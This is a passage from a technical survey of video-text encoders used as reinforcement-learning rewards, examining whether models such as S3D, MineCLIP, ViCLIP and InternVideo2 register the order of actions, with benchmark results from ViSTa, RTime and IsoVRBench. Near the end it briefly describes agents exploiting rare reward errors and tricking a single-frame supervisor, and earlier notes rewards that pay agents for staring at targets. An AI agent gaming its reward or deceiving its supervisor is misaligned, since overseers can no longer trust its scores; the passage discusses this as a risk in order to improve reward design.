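S3D lets frames interact through convolution. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. An ordinary image filter covers a patch of k × k pixels, and a 3D filter covers the same patch over several neighbouring frames. In *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2017) started from I3D, a network with 3D filters, and split most of those filters into two steps, first over space within each frame and then over time at each location. The resulting network, S3D (short for separable 3D network), has 8.77 million weights, compared with 12.06 million in I3D, and was slightly more accurate.

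A filter over time can detect the direction of a change. For example, a filter with weights (−1, 0, 1) might be applied to a spot in the picture that is dark (0) until a robot arm covers it with something bright (1). Over four frames, the brightness is 0, 0, 1, 1. The filter fits at two positions in this sequence and gives 1 at both. If the arm leaves instead, the brightness is 1, 1, 0, 0 and the filter gives −1 at both positions. Averaging the outputs preserves the difference between arriving and leaving, since the averages are 1 and −1.

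In the version of S3D by Miech and colleagues, the convolutions reduce 32 frames of 200 × 200 pixels to a grid of 4 time steps by 6 × 6 image regions, with 1,024 numbers at each position. The network then averages over all 144 positions and maps the result to a vector with 512 entries. The average treats the 4 time steps alike, so the vector can reflect the order of two events only if an earlier filter, or a chain of filters, has combined information from both.

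The other common mechanism is attention, the basic operation of transformer networks. The network computes a weight for each pair of inputs from their contents, then replaces each input's vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors. Attention alone does not account for order. Shuffling the frames shuffles the mixtures in the same way, so their average does not change. Position codes make the weights depend on when a frame occurred as well as on what it shows, so different frame orders can produce different averages.

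The second version of MineCLIP replaces the average with a small two-layer transformer. An image encoder first turns each frame into 512 numbers, and the transformer then combines the results from all 16 frames. *MineDojo* reports that this version is slower but captures more information about time. However, the frames interact only after each has been reduced to 512 numbers. If those numbers omit the exact angle of a hand, the transformer cannot detect whether the hand was turning.

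Networks that mix image patches across frames avoid that bottleneck. *Frozen in Time* (2021) divides each frame into patches, adds learned codes for the frame's place in time and the patch's place in the picture, and passes the patches through 12 blocks with attention over time and space. In *VidLA* (2024), each patch attends to the patches at the same position in other frames, so the network can track changes there. *Expanding Language-Image Pretrained Models for General Video Recognition* (2022) uses average pooling and position codes for time, but also exchanges information between frames while encoding them.

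ViCLIP and InternVideo2 belong to the InternVideo family of encoders. *Multimodal Contextualized Support for Enhancing Video Retrieval System* (2024), which uses ViCLIP to search video, says these encoders reuse transformers pretrained on images and add modules for interaction over short stretches of time and over the whole clip. It notes as a limitation that they encode only 8 consecutive frames. InternVideo2 produces vectors for different positions in space and time, which a learned module then pools.

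| Encoder | Frames per clip | Where frames interact | Can order affect the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3D in RoboCLIP | 32 | In convolutions over time | Yes |
| MineCLIP, averaging version | 16 | Nowhere | No |
| MineCLIP, attention version | 16 | In two transformer layers after the image encoder | Yes |
| ViCLIP | 8 | Inside the video network | Yes |
| InternVideo2 in GenRL | 8 | Inside the video network | Yes |

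A "yes" means only that the network can compute different scores for different orders. Training decides whether it does.

### The goal sentence can lose its order too

The text network also has to distinguish between word orders, and S3D's does not. Miech and colleagues turn up to 16 words into vectors, pass each vector separately through the same small layer, and take the maximum of each entry across the words. The maximum does not depend on word order, so any two sentences with the same words get the same embedding.

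The instructions "press the red button, then the green one" and "press the green button, then the red one" contain the same eight words, so every video earns the same reward for both. If the score happens to favour red first, it does so for either sentence. Improving the video network could not fix this. Using a demonstration video instead of a sentence avoids the problem because the video does not pass through the text network. MineCLIP avoids it by using CLIP's text transformer, which processes the words as a sequence.

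Miech and colleagues also tried recurrent networks and a transformer, which can use word order, but the simple text network was better at finding videos from text. On cooking videos, it placed the right clip among the first ten results for 35.0% of queries, compared with 26.7% for the transformer. They conclude that "detecting and matching the main keywords in each narration is enough" most of the time. Part of the gap may come from the training text, which is automatically transcribed speech and full of errors, but their conclusion fits a more general problem with contrastive training.

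### The caption shortcut

Contrastive training rewards an encoder for picking the right caption out of a batch. Suppose a clip shows somebody closing a drawer, and the wrong captions in the batch are about onions, guitars and bicycles. An encoder that recognizes drawers can pick the right caption without detecting any movement. It needs to detect the direction of movement only if the batch also contains a caption like "opening a drawer".

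A rough calculation shows how little the usual training loss can reward an encoder for learning the order of events. The loss for a clip is −log p, where p is the share of the total score that goes to the true caption. This example assumes one true caption, 128 wrong ones, and an invented 1 in 1,000 chance that each wrong caption describes the same objects with the action reversed. An encoder that scores all 129 captions equally has a loss of log 129 = 4.86. An encoder that recognizes objects perfectly but ignores order fails only when a reversed caption is present, which happens in about 12% of batches. In those batches it splits its score evenly between two captions and has a loss of log 2 = 0.69, so its average loss is about 0.12 × 0.69 = 0.08. Recognizing objects therefore removes 98% of the loss, leaving only 2% that learning order could remove.

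Xie and colleagues provide evidence that the training labels matter as much as the architecture. They trained I3D to classify actions, then tested it with the frames in reverse. On Kinetics, a dataset of everyday activities from YouTube, accuracy was 71.1% whether the frames ran forward or backward. On Something-Something, whose labels include "pushing something from left to right" and its opposite, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 15.2% when the frames were reversed, which suggests that the same architecture learned temporal order when the labels depended on it. These networks choose from a fixed list of labels and have no text encoder, so the result supports the idea that labels affect whether a model learns order, but doesn't test it in the video-text encoders that supply rewards.

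Narrated videos add another difficulty because people often describe a step before or after they do it. Miech and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the clip-narration pairs in HowTo100M are misaligned. They therefore accept several narrations from around the same time as possible matches for a clip. Using five candidate narrations instead of one raised the share of cooking queries with the right clip in the top ten results from 29.1% to 35.0%. It probably also makes the order of neighbouring steps harder to learn. If a cook pours batter and flips the pancake a few seconds later, both clips may count as matches for both "pour" and "flip".

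One way to encourage a network to learn the order of events is to train it with wrong instructions that are harder to rule out. Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023), in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to decide whether an instruction describes a stretch of play in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They take each wrong instruction from another part of the same playthrough, where many of the same ladders, ropes and enemies may appear, so recognizing objects is less likely to be enough. Their network keeps 15 of 150 frames, encodes each one separately, and passes the results through a transformer before averaging. However, this method requires collecting descriptions from the agent's own environment, which a pretrained encoder was meant to make unnecessary.

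### One score at the end or many along the way

RoboCLIP gives one reward at the end of a 128-step episode. The reward doesn't identify which steps led to it, so a bad final push also counts against the good reach before it. Discounting further weakens the signal for early actions. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 127 steps later counts for 0.99¹²⁷ ≈ 0.28 of its value.

MineCLIP's window scores give quicker feedback, but they can also pay an agent for standing still, like the arm that holds the red button. *MineDojo* converts the similarities into the probability P that the window matches the goal and not one of several other prompts. For "shear a sheep", the others include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The paper then tries two rewards:

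- The "direct" reward is P minus 1/N, where N is the number of prompts, or zero if that is negative. With four prompts, P = 0.40 earns 0.15 and P = 0.20 earns nothing.
- The "delta" reward is the change in P since the previous step.

With the direct reward, which subtracts the chance level, agents milked a cow in 64.5% of test episodes, compared with 8.6% with the raw probability, although results with the direct reward varied widely between training runs. On tasks with static objects, raw probabilities could lead an agent to stare at its target without approaching it. To address this, the paper uses the delta reward, which is based on the change in P and so gives nothing for staring while P stays constant.

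The delta reward has a cost for goals that extend over time. Without discounting, its sum over an episode is

(P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (P_T − P_{T−1}) = P_T − P₀

All the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last windows. An agent therefore gains nothing overall from doing the earlier steps in the right order. *MineDojo* uses this reward for tasks such as finding a portal or laying a carpet, where the final windows contain most of the relevant information.

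Dense scores also take more computation. RoboCLIP encodes 32 frames to score a 128-step episode once. If S3D scored every full 32-frame window in that episode, it would process 97 windows, or 3,104 frames, because its convolutions mix the frames from the start and it cannot reuse work from one window in the next. MineCLIP encodes each image separately, stores the result, and reruns only the small transformer. This takes 128 image encodings for the episode, compared with 1,808 for its 113 full windows if it stored nothing. MineCLIP's late interaction between frames may lose fine detail, but it makes scoring every step practical.

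In GenRL, Mazzaglia and colleagues train a network to turn a clip's InternVideo2 embedding into a sequence of states in their world model. A second network moves text embeddings closer to video embeddings, because contrastive training leaves the two in somewhat separate regions of the embedding space. A prompt such as "running" thus becomes a short sequence of target states. At each imagined step, the agent's reward is the cosine similarity between its state and the corresponding target.

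The agent may start far from the first target, for instance lying on the ground, so the program slides the first 8 target states along the imagined trajectory to find where they fit best. Before that point, it compares every state with the first target. From there on, it compares each state with the corresponding target in the sequence. This gives dense feedback while still comparing states in order. But a network generates the whole target sequence from one embedding. If that embedding does not distinguish opening from closing, the network can choose between them only by using what it has learned about how bodies and objects usually move.

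### Encoders in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent video encoders mostly model time instead of averaging frames. *Sparse-Dense Side-Tuner for efficient Video Temporal Grounding* (2025) locates the moment in a video that matches a sentence. It builds on InternVideo2 because that encoder models space and time together. It applies InternVideo2's pooling module to the network's intermediate layers, which worked better than taking a single summary vector, the usual practice with CLIP. *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) gives attention the difference in time and position between any two patches, (t₁ − t₂, x₁ − x₂, y₁ − y₂), so swapping two frames reverses the sign of the time difference. It then pools the patches with learned weights.

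*MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026) uses a different design that leaves all comparison between frames to a language model. It encodes each frame separately as a grid of about 40 × 40 patches, averages neighbouring patches within a frame but not across frames, and passes the result to the language model, which answers in words. It does not directly produce a cosine score, so a designer would have to prompt it for a judgement.

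The training data have changed less than the architectures. *OneVision-Encoder* trains on 221,000 clips from Something-Something, where direction matters, and 50 million from HowTo100M. *Advancing Video-Text Pretraining with Multi-View Captions* (2026) trains on 10 million clips from InternVid, whose original captions are machine-generated, and writes new captions for them. More descriptive captions could weaken the shortcut, but only if they mention how things move and the wrong captions differ in the motion they describe.

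Some reward designers have gone back to single images. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) still compare their method with MineCLIP, but they ask a general vision-language model which of two single images is closer to the goal. They argue that reasoning over several images or video "remains less reliable" in complex scenes. They use the answers to train one model that scores the current image and another that compares it with an image from a few steps earlier. The second model restores a little of the information about change over time that single images lack. In one test, the agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring, so no position is closer to the goal than any other. An agent with only the first model failed to learn this task, but comparing two images was enough to reward the right direction.

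## Controlled tests: whether the encoders register actions and their order

An encoder that mixes information across frames can still give nearly the same score to a video and its reverse. Researchers can test for this without a robot or a training run by playing a finished video backwards or rearranging its steps, then comparing the two versions' scores for the same sentence. They can also keep the video and change the sentence from "opening a drawer" to "closing a drawer". In both tests the objects, room and lighting stay the same, so the encoder cannot tell the versions apart by matching nouns to objects, the shortcut that contrastive training tends to encourage. A score that ignores order picks the right version only half the time, by chance.

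### Doubts about video benchmarks

Retrieval used to be the usual evidence that an encoder understood video. The encoder ranks a gallery of clips by their similarity to a caption, and the researcher counts how often the right clip comes first. But a caption like "a man plays guitar on a stage" fits one frame of the right clip about as well as the whole clip. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh, 2026) cites *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (Lei, Berg and Bansal, 2023) for the finding that a single frame is enough to solve many video-language tasks. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (Bagad and Zisserman, 2025) cites seven papers in which a single frame or an unordered set of frames was enough for common video benchmarks. *Reversed in Time* (Du, Liu and Jin, 2024) found that image-text encoders with no further training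 did about as well as video-text encoders on widely used retrieval tests.

One remedy is to leave the objects out of the query. SSv2-Template, a test from Lei and colleagues, does this with the labels of the Something-Something videos, so that only the action remains. Oyama and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a recent encoder built on a language model, on these queries and on those in MSR-VTT, which mostly describe visible things. The encoder ranked the right clip first for 22.4% of the SSv2-Template queries and 56.1% of the MSR-VTT queries. The two tests use different sets of candidate clips, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much harder the actions are.

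*Test of Time* (2023), by Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek, dealt with "before" and "after", and used reordered or reversed clips as wrong answers in training. *Paxion* (2023), by Wang, Blume and colleagues, supplied a benchmark of tasks that object recognition cannot solve. Wybitul and colleagues drew on it to warn that a model that recognizes objects very well can easily appear to have abilities it lacks.

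### ViSTa: the same actions in a different order

Wybitul and colleagues built on this warning with ViSTa, a dataset that tests whether existing models could supervise tasks whose success can't be judged from the final state alone. It has more than 4,000 videos with step-by-step descriptions. Over 3,000 are set in a virtual home and use clips from ALFRED, a dataset of simulated household chores, often with several clips joined end to end. Over 900 show real rooms and objects, and 53 show Minecraft.

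The number of actions sets a video's level, from 1 to 8. Within a level, the videos form problem sets that each isolate one ability. The sizes below are typical of the virtual home and the real-world videos.

| Problem set | What differs between the videos | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (level 1) | The object | Picking up an apple or a hammer | Up to 40 descriptions and 364 videos |
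| Object properties (level 1) | The object's condition | A drawer that is open or closed | Mostly 2 descriptions and up to 20 videos |
| Actions (level 1) | What happens to the object | Heating a banana, or putting it in a microwave that stays off | 2 to 5 descriptions and up to 50 videos |
| General sequences (levels 2–8) | One or more of the steps | Opening a drawer and picking up a banana, or some other pair of steps | 8 or 9 descriptions with one video each |
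| Permutations (levels 2–8) | Only the order of the steps | The fork and the sink | 2 or 3 descriptions with one video each |

A model scores each video against every description in its problem set, and the highest score counts as the model's answer. Wybitul and colleagues tested three models:

- CLIP embeds 32 equally spaced frames, and the program averages the results. This score is order-blind by construction.
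- ViCLIP embeds 8 equally spaced frames together as one clip.
- GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI that accepts images, describes each of 16 frames in words. In the household tests, a second conversation then compares those descriptions with the candidate summaries, without access to the frames. The prompt says that the kinds of action and their order matter more than the exact objects.

For all three, the program standardizes the scores before choosing an answer. It converts each video's scores into shares that add up to 1, then measures how far each share is above or below the average for that description. Suppose one video has a cosine of 0.30 with "open the door" and 0.26 with "close the door", while another has 0.29 and 0.27. The raw scores give "open" for both, but the second video has an above-average share for "close", so its answer changes to "close". Wybitul and colleagues report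 that standardizing greatly improved the results. It also makes the test more like reinforcement learning, where the goal sentence stays fixed and only the differences between episodes matter.

The measure of success is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each description. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the fraction of the videos matched to a description that belong to it, and recall R is the fraction of the description's own videos that the model matched to it. In a permutation set of three videos with three descriptions, a model that always gives the same answer has P = 1/3 and R = 1 for that description. Its F1 is 0.5 there and 0 for the other two, so its macro F1 is 0.17. ViSTa uses such constant answers as its baseline. Random guessing averages about 0.27, because its correct guesses are spread over all three descriptions, so a score slightly above the baseline is not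 evidence that a model registers the order of actions.

Wybitul and colleagues plot their F1 scores without printing the values. The plots clearly show that all three models recognized objects well. CLIP and ViCLIP did worse on properties, such as whether a lamp was on, and poorly on actions. GPT-4o was much better on actions but still had trouble with heating and cooling. Even a sum of frame scores can in principle reward a process goal such as switching a microwave on, but not reliably if the encoder has difficulty recognizing whether an appliance is on.

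The models also did better on real videos than on simulated ones. In a small test, no model made a mistake on nine real videos of somebody picking an object from a cluttered table, but every model made at least one mistake on simulated versions with similar movements, angles and backgrounds. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that simulated scenes are less like the models' training data. If so, an encoder's accuracy on real footage overstates its usefulness for agents that train in simulators.

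CLIP and ViCLIP stayed barely above the baseline on permutations. This was expected for CLIP, but ViCLIP's failure is more informative because frames interact inside its network. Sparse sampling cannot fully explain that failure, because ViCLIP gets only one frame per action with eight actions but four per action with two.

GPT-4o did clearly better on short permutations. Its score began to fall after level 4 and was about half its starting value with eight actions. At that length the model had only two frames per action, so part of the decline may be due to missing evidence rather than a failure to reason about order.

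The evidence for this decline comes mainly from the virtual home, which has 33 permutation problems at each level from 3 to 8. The real-world videos have eight per level and show no large drop as tasks get longer, though the results vary too much to be conclusive. The joins between simulated clips can also produce small jumps, such as an object suddenly changing in the agent's hand. Wybitul and colleagues think models with such low frame rates probably miss these jumps.

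### Why general sequences need no sense of order

CLIP did well on the general sequences, and continued to do well as they grew from two actions to eight. Each of these problem sets has a base video and several variants, which either share its opening steps and then diverge or differ from the start. If the base video shows someone picking up a banana and putting it in a closet, a variant might use a drawer instead. An encoder can then choose the right description by recognizing the closet, whether it appears first or last. Longer sequences have more steps, but they can also have more objects that distinguish them from the alternatives.

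The effect of the number of frames fits this explanation. Wybitul and colleagues ran CLIP with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 frames, and its scores on general sequences rose with more frames. Sampling more frames makes CLIP less likely to miss the closet. The number of frames made little difference for single actions.

With 8 frames each, CLIP still did much better than ViCLIP on general sequences, even though ViCLIP was designed for video. Wybitul and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's larger size, since they consider the other differences between the two models minimal. Larger models tend to recognize objects better, and these problems depend on object recognition. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate size, because the two encoders also had different training data and there was no comparison between large and small versions of the same encoder. The result does show that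 any advantage ViCLIP got from native video input was too small to make up for whatever it lacked.

### Opening or closing

ViCLIP and GPT-4o date from 2024 or earlier, and ViSTa's permutations are fairly long. Newer tests use a single action and change only its direction.

Du and colleagues built RTime around reversed footage, with 21,000 videos and ten captions for each. A clip of a woman opening a laptop, played backwards, becomes a clip of a woman closing one. Bagad and Zisserman report results for the simplest version of the test, in which the encoder gets one caption and chooses between the clip and its reversed copy. InternVideo2, the encoder family that GenRL uses, was right 50.0% of the time, the same as chance. Fine-tuning on RTime's training videos hardly helped older encoders. CLIP4Clip reached 49.8% and UMT 51.2%, while a version of UMT trained with harder wrong answers reached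 54.5%.

Reversed footage can look unnatural, as when spilled water flows back into a glass. Bagad and Zisserman therefore also test encoders on real videos of opposite actions from three datasets of everyday activity. For each action name, the encoder ranks videos of that action and its opposite. The score is mean average precision, which is high when the correct videos rank first and about 50 when the ranking is random. A separate test replaces the opposite action with unrelated ones, such as "folding paper" for "opening a door".

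| Encoder | Opposite actions, Something-Something | Opposite actions, EPIC | Opposite actions, Charades | Unrelated actions, Something-Something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 6.3 |
| CLIP, averaged frames | 52.0 | 51.0 | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| InternVideo2 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 50.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 72.0 | 62.1 | 65.3 | 43.4 |
| Tarsier 2 | 77.7 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 26.9 |
| Tarsier 2 after training on text | 88.9 | 81.1 | 71.4 | 66.7 |

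On Something-Something, InternVideo2 scored almost twice as high as averaged CLIP at separating unrelated actions, but both were near chance at separating opposite actions on all three datasets. This is probably the clearest evidence that taking several frames as input does not ensure that a video-text encoder registers motion.

Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Tarsier 2 use a language model that takes video as input. To get a vector from Tarsier 2, Bagad and Zisserman give it the video, ask it to summarize the video in one word, and record the network's internal state just before it produces that word. They do the same for a sentence and compare the two vectors as usual. Both models did clearly better than chance before any special training.

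Bagad and Zisserman then trained Tarsier 2 on 20,000 sets of three sentences, without any videos. In some sets, two sentences described the same action and the third described its opposite. This training improved the network's results on video, which suggests that it was already extracting much of the direction of movement from the frames and was weaker at comparing video with text.

### How small the difference in score can be

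A ranking test shows which clip scores higher but not by how much, and a reinforcement-learning agent also depends on that margin. Oyama and colleagues measured it for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B on 990 pairs from RTime. The average cosine similarity between a clip and its reversed copy was 0.951.

Let v and v′ be the embeddings of the forward and reversed clips, and t and t′ those of their two captions, all with length 1. The forward caption prefers the right clip by t · v − t · v′, and the reversed caption by t′ · v′ − t′ · v. These two margins add up to

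(t − t′) · (v − v′)

The average length of t − t′ was 0.669, and that of v − v′ was only 0.290. The average cosine between the two differences was 0.089, so reversing the clip changed its embedding a little, but mostly in a direction unrelated to the change in the caption. Multiplying the three averages gives a rough value for the sum, 0.669 × 0.290 × 0.089 ≈ 0.017, or less than 0.01 per caption. An agent trained with this reward would gain about a hundredth of a point for closing the laptop instead of opening it, and a slightly different camera angle could easily change the reward by more.

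The retrieval results are consistent with such a thin margin. With only forward clips in the gallery, the encoder ranked the right one first for 89.5% of captions. After Oyama and colleagues added the reversed copies, that fell to 55.5%. Guessing between each clip and its reversed copy would have given about 45%.

The network seems to compute more about time than its final vector retains. Oyama and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of each of its 36 layers. Information about the direction of time peaked between about layers 15 and 28 and faded toward the output, while information about appearance did not. *ORDO* (2026), which presents a method for training video models on questions that depend on frame order, found a similar loss in Qwen3-VL-8B. A classifier using the video information in the middle layers could distinguish speeding up from slowing down with 80% accuracy,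 but one using the last position, where the model forms its answer, reached at most 62%.

Oyama and colleagues also trained the encoder to push each clip away from its reversed copy. The 55.5% rose to 63.2% with no loss of ordinary retrieval, but this is still far from reliable.

Their analysis checks how much of the gain from training depends on order, because an encoder can improve on an action benchmark without making better use of order. They reverse the test clips, keep the captions, and remeasure the gain. If the gain is a + b on the original clips and a − b on the reversed ones, then b is the part that depends on order. For example, if a gain of 10 points becomes a loss of 6 points, then a = 2 and b = 8, so order accounts for 80% of the original gain. Order accounted for 77% and 78% of the gain on opposite actions from datasets that the training had not used, but only 29% on SSv2-Template,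 where the training had used the same captions with other clips.

### Sequences of events and words like "not"

An encoder that can tell opening from closing may still confuse "red, then green" with "green, then red". Vinoground, a benchmark of paired clips and captions that differ only in the order of events, tests something closer to an ordered-subtask goal. A pair counts as correct only if each clip matches its own caption better than the other caption, and each caption matches its own clip better than the other clip. Random scores would get 16.7% of pairs right. Every embedding model that Oyama and colleagues tested did worse than that, including the one they had trained with reversed clips. A model can score below chance without having learned the wrong order, because an encoder that scores the same caption higher for both clips always fails, while random scores are sometimes correct.

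Path constraints have received less attention. None of ViSTa's problem sets asks whether an agent avoided doing something throughout a video. The nearest evidence is about negation, which the text network must handle in an instruction like "do not touch the bowl". Bagad and Zisserman report that CLIP placed the right video among its first five results for 50.6% of ordinary queries and 45.8% of queries with a negation. Tarsier 2 scored 25.6% and 18.9% before its training on text, and 65.1% and 65.0% after. The text network's trouble with negation can therefore probably be fixed. But these queries mention things missing from a scene, and recognizing a scene without a bowl is much easier than checking every moment of an episode for a brief touch.

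### Shuffled frames and video models that answer in words

Many recent video models answer questions in words instead of producing a similarity score. The corresponding test is to ask the same question about the same frames in a random order. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) defines order sensitivity as

Δ = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ,ordered − cᵢ,shuffled)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum runs over n questions. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with ordered frames and 52 with shuffled frames, Δ is 0.08. The paper adds a condition with no frames at all, which reveals how many questions the model can answer from the text alone.

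A small Δ can mean that the model ignores order or that the questions don't require it. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two versions of LLaVA-OneVision, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, kept more than 82% of their accuracy across nine benchmarks after shuffling. It attributes this mainly to the benchmarks, on which a model can infer a plausible course of events from isolated frames. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that the effect of frame order on the same models differed greatly between benchmarks. TVBench, Vinoground and TempCompass were fairly sensitive to frame order, and VITATECS was extremely insensitive. A result from a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether the model registers order.

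Comparing different models on the same videos helps to separate the two explanations. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), shuffling the frames barely affected most of the vision-language models. Qwen3-VL's score on one set of emotion videos even rose slightly, from 0.5511 to 0.5538. Two vision-only models scored far lower on shuffled videos. The frame order therefore probably contained useful information that the vision-language models did not use, although the vision-only models may also have scored lower because the shuffled videos of faces were unfamiliar.

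Current models appear to make some use of frame order. *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark about brief events, shuffled the frames for three newer models. Qwen's accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points, Gemma's by 5.2 and Intern's by 2.4. Their accuracy was already low, so Qwen lost more than a quarter of its original 27.3%. Shuffling lowered accuracy on counting questions but not on questions about whether an event was visible. Removing the frames with the decisive events lowered accuracy more than shuffling did, with losses of 7.7 to 15 points on a subset of the questions.

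*ORDO* shuffled or reversed the frames of TOMATO, a test of motion understanding. This lowered the original models' scores by about 9 points and the scores of models trained with the paper's method by 24 to 30 points. On the disordered frames, the trained models scored within 2.3 points of the original models, so almost all of their advantage depended on the correct frame order.

A model can also answer correctly by assuming the usual order of events, such as cutting food, cooking it and then serving it. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tests for this by rearranging the segments of a video into an order such as cut, serve, cook. If the model still answers with the usual order, it is relying on the text rather than the video. This test is particularly relevant to rewards because an agent that is still learning will often do things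 in an unusual order.

### Reward models for generated video

The test closest to reward design comes from video generation. Reward models used to improve video generators score a generated clip against its prompt and usually learn from human preferences between clips. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these models and two general-purpose models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B.

Two independently generated clips usually differ in many ways, so a reward model can match human preferences without detecting the property that matters. Li and colleagues start from one clip and change a single property. Their benchmark has 8,000 pairs, 1,000 for each of eight changes, such as a worse generator, one altered detail in the prompt, or stuttering motion. For the shuffling test, they cut a clip into six segments and rearrange them so that none stays in its original position. They use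 clips with a lot of motion because order would be hard to detect in a nearly still scene.

People preferred the original in all 45 shuffled pairs they judged. The best reward model, VideoReward, did so in 60.8% of 1,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 in 58.9% and Qwen3-VL-8B in 57.1%. Six of the nine reward models were at or below 50%. Some of the very low figures are misleading because Li and colleagues count a tie as an error. LiFT, for example, scored 11.9% but tied on 61% of all pairs in the benchmark. Without ties, the nine models range from 43.0% to 61.0% on shuffled clips.

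Even these scores may overstate how well the models judge order. Shuffling a clip creates up to five abrupt cuts, and a model could detect a cut without encoding which event should come first. Two clips of a robot pressing buttons in opposite orders would not differ in this way.

Increasing the number of frames from four to the most each model could accept raised accuracy on shuffled clips by only 1.5 points on average. VideoReward gained 16.9 points and reached 66.1%, while GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B got worse. Stuttering was easier to detect with more frames, probably because a held image then appears several times in a row. Detecting a shuffle requires comparing moments further apart.

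Published benchmarks did not predict performance on shuffled clips. Li and colleagues ranked the nine reward models on five such benchmarks and compared each ranking with the one for shuffled clips. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 no relation, ranged from −0.15 to 0.37, and none was statistically significant. Nine models are too few to exclude a moderate relation, but the two UnifiedReward models led two of the benchmarks and were near chance on shuffled clips.

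The benchmarks seem to measure other things. GenAI-Bench ranked the nine models in the same order as one of the tests with a weaker generator. On three of the benchmarks, the identities of the two generators that made the clips alone predicted 74% to 78% of the human preferences. TempCompass, a test of temporal understanding, mostly tracked whether a model noticed an altered detail in the prompt. Li and colleagues used only the part in which a model chooses between two captions, so this doesn't contradict the earlier finding that frame order affects TempCompass results.

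### From judging finished videos to training an agent

Li and colleagues also trained reward models on pairs like those in their benchmark. The best of these recognized shuffled clips in 89.5% of cases. They then used it to train a video generator, whose average score on VBench-2.0, a broad test of generated video, rose from 47.3 to 51.5. But on the part of VBench-2.0 that tests whether motions occur in the requested order, the score fell from 19.9% to 13.8%. The drop amounts to 11 videos out of 181 from a single training run, so it may be due to chance. Still, the score did not improve, even though the reward model had become better at recognizing shuffled clips. One possible reason is that a generator rarely produces clips with jumbled segments, so a reward model that penalizes them has little to correct. Its clips have other faults, such as showing two requested motions in the wrong order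 without any visible cut.

The videos in ViSTa and RTime mostly show competent actions from start to finish. A robot early in training produces half-finished reaches, collisions and long pauses, and a useful reward has to rank these too. An encoder that always scores a closing drawer above an opening one may still fail to score a half-closed drawer above one that has barely moved, and the robot needs this distinction to make progress.

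Many of the tests also measure whether a model can pick the right description for a given video. Reinforcement learning requires the reverse, because the description stays fixed and the score has to show which video fits it better. Results on the two tasks can differ considerably. Bagad and Zisserman report that on RTime, Qwen2.5-VL chose the right caption for a clip 66.6% of the time, but the right clip for a caption only 53.4% of the time.

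The videos in a test are fixed, whereas an agent keeps searching for behaviour that scores higher. An error that affects one video in a thousand barely changes test accuracy, but an agent may find it and exploit it in every episode. Wybitul and colleagues cite an experiment by Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) in which agents learned to trick a supervisor that judged them from a single frame.

A poor test result doesn't prove that an encoder is useless as a reward, either. If every episode starts with the drawer open, the agent cannot earn reward by opening it, and an encoder that confuses opening with closing may still reward the right final state. For a simulated figure that has to run, running forward may be easier than running backward. In such cases the environment prevents the mistakes that the encoder would not detect.

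## Training experiments with text goals: image scores against video scores

A researcher would measure what video input adds to training by training the same learner twice on the same sentence, changing only the number of frames the scorer receives. Most published comparisons change the whole encoder instead, so the two scorers also differ in network size and training data.

### What an image score can teach

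Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, each described by a single sentence, and used CLIP to score every frame. For each pose, they kept the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. One of the researchers then watched 100 episodes and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time steps.

By that standard, the humanoid succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. Standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator because the humanoid's feet are round. A humanoid with crossed arms or hands on its hips looks much like one that is just standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot tell these poses apart.

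All eight poses are end-state goals, and the success measure favours staying in the pose. The designer wants the agent to hold the highest-scoring frame here, although the same behaviour ruins the button task.

An image score can also teach a sequence of movements if only the result matters. In the control problem MountainCar, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to roll backwards first to gain speed. With CLIP rewards, the agent failed when the hill and the car were drawn in the usual plain style. After Rocamonde and colleagues added realistic textures, it reached the top in every test for most strengths of the baseline correction.

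The humanoid was similarly sensitive to appearance. It knelt in 36% of episodes with the simulator's standard colours, 91% with more realistic ones, and 100% when the camera position was also improved. Encoder size mattered even more. In two training runs per model, the success rate was 0% with three smaller CLIP models and 100% with the largest.

The scores themselves had improved gradually with size. Rocamonde and colleagues measured this with the EPIC distance between the CLIP reward and human labels of images as "goal" or "not goal". For goals of this kind the distance is

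D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the score and the label. A perfect correlation gives a distance of 0, and no correlation gives 0.71. The distance shrank steadily from one model to the next, but the success rate stayed at zero until it jumped to 100%. This complicates comparisons between encoders. An image encoder that is slightly too weak for a task can fail completely next to a stronger video encoder, and the difference may look like an effect of time.

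### From a sentence to a sequence of target states

The broadest comparison of image and video scores for text goals comes from Mazzaglia and colleagues, who built a system called GenRL. GenRL starts from recordings of the agent's own body, which include camera images and actions but no rewards or captions.

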